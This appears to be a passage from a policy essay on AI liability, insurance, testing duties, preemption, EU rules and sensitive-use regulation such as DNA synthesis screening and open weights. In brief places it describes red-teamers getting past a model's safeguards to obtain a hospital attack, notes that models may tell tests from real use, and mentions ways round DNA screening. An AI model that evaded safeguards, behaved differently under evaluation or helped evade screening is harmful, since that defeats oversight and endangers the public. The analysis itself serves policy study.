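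Normally, though, shareholders lose only what they invested. Courts disregard this protection, or "pierce the corporate veil", mainly when a company is little more than a front for its owner. A large technology company could therefore limit its liability by putting its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets. A statute could make majority owners liable in such cases, but many frontier developers have no parent company, and an investor with a small stake may have no control over safety. Garcia took another route by suing Google partly for its own alleged role in the product, so she did not have to treat it as Character.AI's owner.

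Executives' personal wealth would cover very little of a $200 billion loss, but the threat of losing it or going to prison could still influence the people who decide whether to release a model. Shavell suggested criminal penalties for this reason, but noted that they are costly for society to impose. Such penalties could also drive cautious people out of the job and leave it to those less worried about the risk.

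### Would full liability keep useful models off the market?

A developer that had to pay for all the expected harm from its models would release fewer of them. That is desirable when a model does more harm than good, but developers keep only part of the benefit their models create. Suppose a model would create $1 billion in benefits for society, of which the developer would earn $150 million, and $200 million in expected harm. If the developer were liable for all of that harm, it would cancel the release, although society would have gained $800 million overall.

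Proponents of strict rules reply that governments can subsidise the benefits, for example by paying for medical research that uses AI, without excusing developers from liability for harm. A developer that received $100 million for the public benefits of its model would release it and would still have a reason to make it safer. Subsidies are the better solution in principle, but governments may find a model's benefits as hard to estimate as courts find its risk, so some useful models would probably not be released.

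### What insurers did in 2025 and 2026

Many established insurers tried to limit their exposure to AI harms. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses, available from January 2026, that exclude generative AI harms from general liability cover. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators to let them offer policies with AI exclusions. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time.

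Insurers worry most about many claims arriving together. They can pay for a large loss at one company, but a fault in a popular model could harm thousands of policyholders on the same day. Insurance normally works by spreading risk across customers, but this fails when all the customers depend on the same model.

Other companies have begun selling insurance for AI. In 2025, the start-up Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London launched a policy that covers losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Armilla assesses the tool before offering cover. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also launched in 2025, links insurance for AI agents to an audit against its own standard. Test results therefore already affect whether a customer can get these policies. But the customers are mostly businesses that use or sell AI products, and the policies are mainly concerned with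 everyday failures such as wrong answers and leaked data. There seems to be no public example of a frontier developer whose premium depends on its biology or hacking evaluations.

Frontier developers also appear to have little insurance. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of insurance for AI risks. That is 0.15% of the loss in the example, and a fifth of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed that year to pay authors in a copyright settlement.

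Insurers say they lack the loss data to price these risks. Advocates of compulsory insurance reply that insurers began covering nuclear reactors with almost no accident history, by relying on engineers' judgements and strictly limiting what they would pay, and that they could start the same way with AI and learn from claims and incident reports. This should work for common failures, which will soon produce plenty of claims. The argument is much less convincing for a 1 in 1,000 catastrophe, because even a decade of claims over chatbots' mistakes would reveal little about the chance that a model helps someone start a pandemic.

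## How testing duties and liability affect each other

A court judging whether a developer was careless will probably rely heavily on the developer's own tests, because there is no record of AI catastrophes. No court seems to have ruled yet on what a dangerous-capability evaluation proves in a damages suit, so the best guides are older cases about cars, asbestos, shops and swimming pools.

### One test report in court

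Suppose a developer tests a hosted model in March. In 12 of 200 attempts, its testers get past the safeguards and obtain a working attack on a hospital's network. Their report recommends an extra filter that would cost $2 million, but the developer releases the model in April without it. In August a criminal uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers, a patient dies, and her family sues for negligence.

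The family first has to allege enough facts for the judge to let the case continue. It won't have the report yet, but it may have the summary of test results that the developer had to publish at release. If the case continues, the family can demand internal documents relevant to its claim under American procedure. The developer can ask the judge to keep trade secrets and attack methods out of the public file, but it will usually have to give the report to the family.

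The report makes it hard for the developer to argue that the attack was unforeseeable. It also identifies a cheap precaution, which a claimant needs under Hand's formula. If the logs show that the criminal got past the safeguards in the same way as the testers did, the report also helps the claimant prove causation.

Ignoring a known danger can also lead to punitive damages. In 1981 a California appeal court upheld a $3.5 million punitive award against Ford over a Pinto that caught fire when another car hit it from behind. Ford's crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was weak, and there was evidence that changes costing $15.30 per car would have made it much safer.

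If the developer had installed the filter, the same report would be some of its best evidence, showing that the developer had looked for a danger, found it and paid to reduce it. Not installing the filter might also be defensible if the developer had recorded good reasons, such as tests showing that the filter blocked hospitals' own security staff.

A clean report would be of limited help to the developer. The family's expert could ask which version the developer tested, with what tools, and how many times. The number of tests matters because a few failed attempts rule out very little. The rules of evidence also favour the family, which can normally use the developer's report to prove the facts in it. To use the report for the same purpose, the developer has to show that an exception to the rule against hearsay applies, for instance because the report was a routine business record. The developer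 can more easily use the report to show what its staff believed at the time.

### Custom, published frameworks and statutes

Following common practice isn't a complete defence, as Hand's tugboat case showed, but it is still evidence of reasonable care. Falling below common practice usually hurts a defendant more than meeting it helps. Frontier developers have few settled customs, but most published frameworks set capability thresholds, so a developer without them would have to explain why. Developers have not similarly agreed on how many attempts a test needs.

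A company's own rules don't normally define reasonable care. In a 2002 case about a woman who slipped on a puddle at a Walmart, Indiana's Supreme Court held that the jury shouldn't measure the store's care by its staff manual, because a company may ask more of its employees than the law does. Companies would write less demanding manuals if courts punished them for setting higher standards. The same reasoning could apply to AI developers' safety frameworks, but a large developer that breaks its own framework may also be breaking a state law.

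In most American states, breaking a safety statute without a good excuse counts as negligence in itself. In California it creates a presumption of negligence, which the defendant can rebut. The claimant also has to show that the breach caused the harm and that the statute aimed to prevent that kind of harm. In an English case from 1874, a storm washed sheep off a ship that lacked the pens required by law. The sheep's owner lost the case because the pens were meant to stop disease from spreading.

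The developer in the hospital case could make a similar argument, because the state laws are about catastrophic risks and the attack killed one patient. The family would reply that an attack on a hospital is a smaller instance of the same danger. The family would also need to show that the breach caused the attack. Filing an incident report late wouldn't have caused it, but releasing the model without a safeguard that the framework promised might have. Akerman, a law firm, considers it an open question whether private claimants can use breaches of the Illinois act to support other claims, such as consumer protection claims.

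Compliance with a statute is usually evidence of care but not a full defence, because statutes tend to set minimum standards. Some states give it more weight. Florida presumes that a product is not defective if it met the government safety standards relevant to the injury, and defective if it did not. A developer would struggle to benefit from a rule like this by following its own framework, because the developer, not the government, chose most of the contents.

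### When a developer would rather not know

If a bad test result helps claimants, a developer may save money by not testing. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a particular flaw. A test that always finds the flaw costs $1 million, and the repair costs $30 million, mostly because of delay. If the flaw isn't repaired, it has a 10% chance of causing $1 billion of harm. Victims would have a 20% chance of winning against a developer that never tested, and a 90% chance against one that found the flaw and ignored it.

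| The developer's choice | Expected cost to the developer |
|---|---|
| Don't test | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 × $1 billion = $2 million |
| Test, and repair any flaw | $1 million + 0.1 × $30 million = $4 million |
| Test, and ignore any flaw | $1 million + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 × $1 billion = $10 million |

In this illustrative example, not testing is the cheapest choice for the developer, even though spending $4 million would prevent $10 million of expected harm. There is evidence of similar behaviour in cybersecurity. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people who deal with data breaches and found that lawyers often restricted what investigators wrote down, and sometimes told them not to write a report. Frontier developers have other reasons to test, including EU law and their own security, so this incentive may mainly affect how thoroughly they test and what they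 record.

A legal duty to test is the most direct remedy. But in the example, even a $1 million fine that was certain to be imposed would only raise the cost of not testing to $3 million, still less than $4 million. The law would also have to specify an adequate test, or developers could comply by running a weak one.

Courts could instead treat a failure to test as carelessness. In 1973 a federal appeals court ruled that asbestos manufacturers must have an expert's knowledge of their products and must test them. The claimant would still have to prove what the missing test would have found. California's Supreme Court faced a similar lack of evidence in 1970, after a father and son drowned unseen in a motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the warning sign the law required in place of one. The court made the motel prove that its breach hadn't caused the deaths, because a lifeguard would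 have been a witness. If courts did the same for missing tests, and victims' chance of winning rose above 40%, testing and repairing would become the developer's cheapest choice. This seems the best remedy when a developer skips a well-known test, but it is less useful for new dangers that have no accepted test.

Limited confidentiality would make developers more willing to write things down. Federal law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of damages suits, and a 2005 law protects the safety reports that hospitals share with specialist organisations, though not patients' medical records. But a developer could then ignore a bad result. If the developer in the example found the flaw and did nothing, it would expect to pay $90 million with the report in evidence, but only $20 million without it. It would therefore make the $30 million repair only if the report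 could be used in evidence. For this reason, any protection should cover candid discussion but not test results. In 1992 the federal appeals court for the western states refused to protect routine safety reviews, partly because it doubted that companies would stop doing them without protection.

Disclosure orders help claimants only if the records exist. A court can penalise a company for destroying evidence when the company expects a lawsuit, but that doesn't help if the evidence was never recorded. Disclosure therefore works best alongside a duty to keep records. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would combine the two for the largest developers. An outside verifier would report at least every six months to the government and the developer at the same time, and the verifier and developer would each keep an unredacted copy for five years. The bill exempts the government's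 copies from freedom-of-information requests, but that exemption alone wouldn't stop a court from ordering disclosure.

### Europe's presumption of defect

EU law connects safety rules to liability more directly. Under Article 10 of Directive 2024/2853, the new product liability directive, a court must presume that a product is defective if the claimant shows that it doesn't comply with mandatory product safety requirements, in EU or national law, intended to protect against the risk that injured the claimant. The company can rebut the presumption. The claimant still has to prove that the defect caused the damage, though the court must presume this too if the damage is typical of that kind of defect.

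The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as accuracy and record-keeping, should fit this rule well once they apply. The directive's preamble mentions products that lack legally required logging.

It is much less clear whether Article 55, which requires providers to evaluate models with systemic risk, also fits. The duty is mandatory, and its purposes include protecting health and safety. But it regulates what the provider does, and an untested model could still be safe. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, argues that the AI Act follows the usual template of product-safety law, but that general-purpose AI is more of a service and doesn't fit that template.

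Article 55 also concerns large-scale harm, so it would be hard to use for the woman in the earlier example who was injured after following her health app's dosing advice. Someone hurt in a major cyberattack would have a better argument. Until the Court of Justice rules, it is safest to assume that skipping an evaluation does not trigger the presumption by itself. Failing to mitigate a known risk or secure the model is more likely to trigger it, because those failures affect the product. A breach of the voluntary Code of Practice can't trigger the presumption alone, though a court might treat the breach as evidence that the provider broke Article 55.

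The presumption also doesn't pass automatically from one company to another. If the health app were a high-risk system and its German maker had skipped a required test, a court might presume that the app was defective. To recover from the American developer as well, the woman would have to show that the model was defective and made the app defective. The developer could defend itself by proving that the defect came from the app's design or the German company's instructions. If both companies were liable, she could claim the full amount from either.

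Test results can also affect how the companies share liability, because the AI Act requires model providers to tell firms that build on their models about the models' capabilities and limitations. A developer that had warned the German company about dosing errors would have a good argument that the company should bear most of the cost.

### Safe harbours and California's SB 813

A safe harbour gives developers a reason to accept outside checks by reducing their liability if they pass. California considered a strong one in 2025. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the original bill would have let the Attorney General designate private organisations to certify AI models and applications. If a product was certified when the injury occurred, defendants would have had a complete defence to claims for personal injury and property damage, except in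 cases of intentional misconduct.

The committee objected that this would protect not just developers but also businesses that used certified products carelessly. In its example, a company notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car then killed a pedestrian, the family could not recover damages from the company or the developer. The committee also expected businesses to avoid examining certified products, so that nobody could show they had caused harm intentionally.

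The bill's author agreed to replace the defence with a presumption that a certified developer had taken due care, which claimants could rebut with evidence. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) summarised a version with this presumption in May 2025, but the act that Governor Newsom signed on September 9, 2026 doesn't include it. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to develop criteria for designating verifiers by January 1, 2028, but developers don't have to use a verifier. An audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a damages suit, and failing to meet a standard doesn't create liability by itself. Courts already treat compliance in a similar way. BSA, a software industry group, had called a state scheme for verifiers premature.

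The argument for a stronger safe harbour depends on five premises:

1. Developers can't predict how much care a court will demand, so they delay useful models or avoid recording dangers.
2. Protection from lawsuits is valuable enough to make them accept checks they would otherwise refuse.
3. Private experts can update standards faster than legislators or agencies can.
4. Verifiers will apply the standards honestly even if developers choose and pay them.
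5. A model that meets the standard really is safe enough to justify limiting victims' claims.

The first premise is plausible, because Hand's formula depends heavily on probabilities that nobody can measure. The second is more doubtful for catastrophes, because a developer that could never pay the damages gains little from protection against claims. The academics and civil society experts who supported SB 813 relied largely on the third premise.

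Critics often object to the fourth. The Judiciary Committee feared that certifiers would compete for clients by lowering their standards. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI made a similar objection to Anthropic's draft federal bill, which does not require evaluators to have a licence. Licensing would reduce this problem if the regulator were willing to withdraw licences.

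The fifth premise is the weakest. Test scores depend on the evaluator's effort, models may distinguish tests from real use, and almost no data link good results to fewer accidents. Even long experience with a standard doesn't settle the matter. Michigan shielded makers of federally approved drugs from most lawsuits for more than 25 years before voting to repeal the protection in 2023, even though drug approval requires far more evidence than any current AI audit. A rebuttable presumption handles this weakness better than immunity because a victim can still show that the standard missed the danger that caused the injury.

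The FRONTIER Act would protect licensed verifiers, rather than developers, from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed. The only exception would be for death or serious injury caused by a verifier's wilful misconduct, which the claimant would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Few organisations would accept this work if one mistake could cost them billions of dollars. But the protection would remove most of the legal pressure on verifiers to be careful, leaving the threat of losing their licences. Certifiers elsewhere do face negligence claims. In 2021 a Paris appeal court found the German company TÜV Rheinland negligent in certifying the maker of faulty breast implants. Capping verifiers' liability at an amount they could insure would keep some legal pressure on them to be careful.

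### What federal bills would do to damages suits

Congress could override state rules on testing and disclosure but leave state tort law in place. Victims could then still sue over negligence or a defective product. If Congress overrode state tort law too, victims might have no way to get compensation unless it created one.

The FRONTIER Act mostly takes the narrower approach. Section 9 would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside auditing, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the section is meant to block. The section would preserve "generally applicable laws" that don't target AI developers, which should include ordinary negligence and product liability.

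A court could still read Section 9 to block some damages suits, because it also covers any "other requirement" that a state adopts or enforces. The US Supreme Court has held that the word "requirement" can include duties that courts enforce through damages. In 2008 it used this reading to block a suit by a patient injured when a federally approved heart catheter burst. The next year it allowed a suit over a drug's warning label, partly because Congress had passed no similar clause for drugs. A developer could therefore argue that a verdict against it for not hiring outside testers was a state requirement about auditing. The exception for generally applicable laws seems to answer that argument well, but a sentence expressly preserving damages suits would be safer.

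The bill would also affect lawsuits indirectly. If it displaced California's duty to follow a safety framework, victims could no longer use a breach of that duty to prove negligence. They might be able to use a breach of the bill's own duties instead.

According to Stanciuc, Anthropic's draft covers the same three areas and leaves child-safety and civil-rights laws in place. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, wrote that it "preserves the role of state common law on liability" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). He said the promised rewrite of the preemption wording would make clearer that states can still help set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's capacity to shut down a model. Mowshowitz mainly objects that the proposed federal standard is too weak to justify overriding state law.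 In December Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he had not read the draft and that the team had gone beyond its intended task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*.

Cimino's description leaves a problem for damages suits, because "common law" usually means rules made by judges and some liability rules are statutes. California's Civil Code contains both the state's basic negligence rule and its ban on defendants blaming an AI system for acting autonomously. If the final bill preserved only common law, developers could argue that it displaced both rules. A clause preserving liability under state law, whatever its source, would avoid that dispute.

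Other proposals are harder to judge. Senate negotiators have discussed a federal duty of care that would come with an override of state AI laws, but they had published no text when Stan (2026) described the talks in September in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. If the override covered tort law and only the government could enforce the new duty, victims would be worse off than they are now. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls the Great American AI Act the best federal framework proposed by July, but thinks its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good as written. By contrast, the model bill in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* would expressly recognise that existing common law applies to AI.

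The best argument for displacing tort law is that juries in fifty states could demand different precautions for the same model, even if federal experts had approved its design. That argument is strong only if the federal review is thorough. Congress accepted a version of the argument for vaccines in 1986, when it restricted lawsuits against manufacturers but also set up a fund that compensates injured people without proof of fault. The FRONTIER Act has neither a comparable approval process nor a compensation fund, which is a good reason for it not to restrict damages suits.

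## Rules for sensitive uses and wider access to AI

Pre-deployment testing and liability both put pressure on the companies that make AI. Governments can also regulate what people do with it, particularly in sensitive uses, where error or abuse can seriously affect health, safety, rights or security. Supporters often argue that if the law controls the uses where harm is likely, developers can offer the models themselves much more widely.

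For any particular harm, the claim depends on three conditions. Someone must be able to distinguish the harmful use from harmless ones that look similar. A person or company within the law's reach must control a step that the harm requires. The rule must also apply before the harm occurs, since a penalty afterwards has the same weaknesses as liability.

A rule that mostly meets these conditions can still let a lot through. Suppose regulators can identify 90% of the harmful uses, someone within reach controls a necessary step in 80% of those, and the rule acts in time in 90% of what remains. The share of harm it prevents is

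0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.65.

If any one of these figures is close to zero, the result is too, however good the others are. Wider access is worth having if its benefit *B* exceeds the harm that gets past the rules:

*B* > (1 − *s*) · *H*,

where *H* is the harm that wider access would cause without any use rules and *s* is the share that the rules prevent. A mediocre rule may be good enough when *H* is small. When *H* is a pandemic, preventing 65% of it is not much comfort.

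### Banned and high-risk uses in the EU

The EU's AI Act has the most comprehensive rules on how AI is used. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and scraping facial images from the internet to build recognition databases. The newest ban covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people who haven't consented. It has applied since December 2, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. A company that breaks a ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

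High-risk uses of AI are legal under certain conditions. These uses include sorting CVs, scoring exams, assessing people for loans, and performing safety functions in transport or surgery. The provider must manage the system's risks, use suitable data, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. The organisation using the system must assign competent people to oversee it. These duties depend on the use, so a company that builds a hiring tool must meet them whether the underlying model is open-weight or hosted.

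Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026. Nine days before that, the EU published the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed them, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* explains. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, gives the new dates for high-risk systems and the dates for the transparency rules:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| First eight banned practices | February 2025 |
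| Telling people that they are talking to an AI system, and labelling deepfakes | August 2, 2026 |
| Ban on systems that generate abuse material or non-consensual intimate images | December 2, 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks on output from generators already on sale in August 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside products that other EU laws cover | August 2, 2028 |

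The Commission had argued for a delay because the technical standards companies would use to comply were not ready. That is a fair reason, but the delay means that an applicant unfairly rejected by a hiring system has to rely on older discrimination and data protection law until December 2027.

### California's rules for companion chatbots

California's SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, covers companion chatbots such as Character.AI, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. The operator must have a published protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, which includes referring them to a crisis service. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must tell them they are talking to an AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content. Unlike the state laws on frontier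 models, SB 243 lets injured people sue. They can recover their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

The law applies to the right party, because most teenagers use commercial apps whose operators are easy to find. Identifying the sensitive use is harder. The special protections for minors depend on what the operator knows about a user's age, and a 14-year-old can enter a false date of birth. Another California law, AB 1043, addresses this problem. As passed in 2025, it requires operating systems to send a user's age bracket to apps from January 2027. A general-purpose assistant can also gradually become a companion without the user or the operator choosing that use.

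Illinois went further in August 2025 by banning AI from providing therapy, though licensed therapists can still use it for administrative work. Such a ban is easier to enforce against an app that advertises itself as a therapist than against a general chatbot that someone talks to about their depression. It may also take away help from people who can't afford a human therapist, so the case for it depends on how good the chatbots are and what other help those people could get.

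### Screening orders for DNA

Some rules on sensitive uses of AI apply to a step outside the model. Turning a dangerous genetic design into a pathogen usually requires physical DNA, which laboratories order from specialised suppliers or make with a benchtop machine. On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a policy on screening these orders. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), explains how the policy works.

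Recipients of federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, only from approved suppliers. A supplier must send every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, to a NIST-verified screener, which checks the sequence against a list of dangerous ones. The supplier must also verify the customer's identity, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A benchtop machine must block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use.

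Suppliers used to declare for themselves that they followed the federal framework. Now NIST will test them, and the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding immediately and be ineligible for it for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

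### Between secrecy and open weights

Developers don't have to choose between keeping a model secret and publishing its weights. Several intermediate forms of access are already in use:

| Form of access | Who is vetted, and how | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | The first customers, by the developer, the government or both | Everyone else has to wait |
| Trusted access for cyber defenders | Security professionals, through checks on identity, work and security controls | Some privacy, and access for defenders without the right evidence |
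| Trusted access for biologists | Invited researchers, by the developer and the US government | Most biologists can't use the strongest models for professional work |
| Public hosted access | Usually nobody, though filters check requests | Legitimate work that the filters block |
| Open weights | Nobody | The developer's ability to monitor, correct or withdraw the model |

OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2 in 2019, publishing the model in four sizes over nine months while it looked for signs of misuse. In June 2026, the US government began to help decide who got access to new models first. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reported that OpenAI had restricted GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration approved. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. Earlier in June, Anthropic had taken Fable 5 and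 Mythos 5 offline days after unveiling them, because a government directive blocked foreign nationals from using them. It then got permission to offer Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

Trusted access can last much longer than a staged release. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's public models block most cybersecurity work, because the same abilities help attackers and defenders. Vetted professionals can apply for weaker filters. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms for three tiers:

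| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing and writing attack code | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Main evidence | Identity and a description of the work | A professional record, such as testing accreditation or certified staff | Authority to test such systems, and a reason the other tiers are not enough |
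| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though demand has caused delays | None |

At every tier, Anthropic forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data. It normally keeps data on how members use the models to look for misuse, though some organisations are exempt. Members need separate approval to do security work for clients. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a breach of its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

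Published terms are an advantage. An independent researcher with a passport and a phone can find out what to submit, and a small testing firm can qualify without the accreditations that a large one would have. But Anthropic keeps a lot of discretion. It also considers applicants' legal environment and the risk that someone could compel them to hand over access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or police. These factors are sensible, but applicants can't tell how much each one matters. The US government also helps review every application for Specialized Access, including those from other countries.

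Biologists have fewer options. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* says that Claude Fable models block professional queries in biology and drug development, so researchers have to use the company's Opus models. Anthropic is working with the US government to set up an access programme for life scientists and has enrolled the first participants. The programme was invitation-only in September, according to IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026). Biology probably needs stricter vetting than cybersecurity, because people can't be protected from a biological threat as quickly as software can be patched. But a filter meant to stop misuse can also delay a vaccine researcher's work by months.

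The federal government's access scheme is much less transparent than Anthropic's. Under Executive Order 14409, "trusted partners" get early access to models that the NSA has designated as especially capable at hacking. The Federation of American Scientists points out that there are no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner, so outsiders can't assess whether a company qualifies. It wants NIST to publish criteria based on what an organisation does, after consulting the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. NIST could easily do this without revealing the classified tests. Public criteria would also help organisations such as small water companies, which may need protection more than a large bank but are less likely to know the right officials.

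### Automated hiring: a good fit

Automated hiring meets all three conditions fairly well. An auditor can identify discrimination by comparing how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it passes 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, the women's rate is two-thirds of the men's, well below the four-fifths benchmark that US agencies adopted in 1978. The employer is easy to find and controls the necessary step, because it decides whom to hire. It can also test the tool before using it on real applicants.

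Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which requires employers to get an independent bias audit of an automated hiring tool within the year before they use it. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants. Compliance has been poor. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18, though many of the others may have decided that the law didn't cover their software. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that city officials had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the comptroller's own auditors found at least 17 possible cases.

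More inspectors and a clearer definition of the tools the law covers could fix these failures. The failures have nothing to do with whether a model's weights are public, so restricting access to models would do very little to make hiring fairer, and the claim about wider access holds for this use.

### Pathogen design: only at the chokepoints

Rules on how AI is used work less well against pathogen design, because a vaccine researcher and a terrorist may ask a model the same questions. The developer of a hosted model can at least check who is asking. With open weights, legal controls often can't apply until someone needs materials or services from another person. DNA synthesis is one of the best points to apply them, because the order reveals the sequence and the supplier, usually an established business, can screen the order before shipping the DNA.

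Success depends on how many suppliers take part. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set out the 2030 targets of Sentinel Bio, a non-profit. They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose exactly 80% of suppliers screen, and each of those catches 90% of dangerous orders. An attacker who chose a supplier at random would have a

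0.8 × 0.9 = 72%

chance of detection. An attacker who knew which suppliers didn't screen would have no chance of detection at all. Sentinel Bio therefore also wants policies to leave enough uncertainty that attackers can't easily find the weak suppliers. The new US policy may make this harder, because a public list of approved suppliers also shows who isn't on it.

The policy also doesn't cover privately funded buyers, and NTI notes that suppliers serving only those buyers have little reason to pay for screening. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarises criticisms that biosecurity experts made to *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warned that an attacker could order many fragments shorter than 50 nucleotides from different suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that people can modify DNA without synthesising it from scratch, and that the rules don't cover the many benchtop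 machines already in laboratories. Both still consider screening worthwhile.

AI makes some of these gaps more serious. Monrad and colleagues say that AI agents may be able to get around many current screening methods, and that new ways of assembling DNA from short pieces mean gene-length screening is not enough on its own. DNA screening and model safeguards therefore work better together, and it would be a mistake to remove one because the other exists.

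Congress could close the largest gap by requiring screening that covers every supplier and customer of synthetic DNA. NTI wants it to combine two bipartisan screening bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197. In June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter for mandatory screening alongside leaders of companies that make DNA, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). American law can't bind every supplier abroad, but Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to the US market.

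### Anonymous cyberattacks: a poor fit

Rules on how AI may be used can do very little to stop an anonymous attacker using an open-weight model. Hacking is already illegal, and someone willing to break that law won't obey another one about AI. The attacker may live beyond the reach of the victim's police, and doesn't need to order anything that a supplier could inspect. A request to find flaws in a program looks the same whether it comes from the program's owner or a thief. The attack may be over before anyone notices it.

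In late September and early October 2026, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the attacker used an open-source hacking tool developed in China and powered by a DeepSeek model.

Computing power is the most plausible remaining chokepoint. The largest open models need several expensive chips, which many criminals would have to rent. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers. Such checks would catch careless attackers, but others could use a stolen account, a front company or a provider in another country. The checks would not affect smaller models that run on an attacker's own computer.

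Restricting the strongest hosted models can still give defenders time to repair their systems, though that time may be short. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that in September 2026 an American developer tested an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu and found that it could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. With a five-month head start, a hospital that takes eight months to install a repair would still be exposed for three months.

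Money and technical help for defenders may do more than another rule on AI use. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announced a $1 billion commitment to subsidised models, training and support for essential services. Anthropic (2026) launched free security scans for open-source projects in October, but admitted that its efforts had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Finding flaws has become much easier, but people still have to check and fix them.

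### The case for open weights

Research is one of the best reasons to publish weights. Scientists can study how an open model works internally and repeat an experiment on exactly the same model years later. With a hosted model, they may not know which model answered. Fable 5.1's safety filters, for example, can pass a biology question to Opus 5, and IntuitionLabs advises researchers to record when this happens. But publishing weights doesn't reveal everything about a model. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) distinguishes open-weight models from fully open-source ones, whose developers also release the code and training data.

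Open models also put pressure on prices. Defenders benefit too, because a security researcher who fails Anthropic's vetting can still get a capable model.

The argument about concentrated power became more concrete in June 2026, when one government directive cut off foreign users of two leading models. Nobody can withdraw a model that a user has already downloaded. Open weights spread power only to a limited extent, since few organisations can afford to train a frontier model. But a country's businesses are still better off with several models they can run themselves than depending entirely on two or three American companies.

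Supporters of openness also argue that critics should count only the risk a new model adds beyond the tools attackers already have. In 2024 the NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, used this approach and found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights, so it recommended monitoring the risk instead. The principle still seems right, but the finding is out of date, because an open model that can write complete attacks adds much more to what criminals can do than the models of 2024 did.

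### The House report on Chinese models

Concern about China has made the dispute more political. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Its main examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and inventory, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

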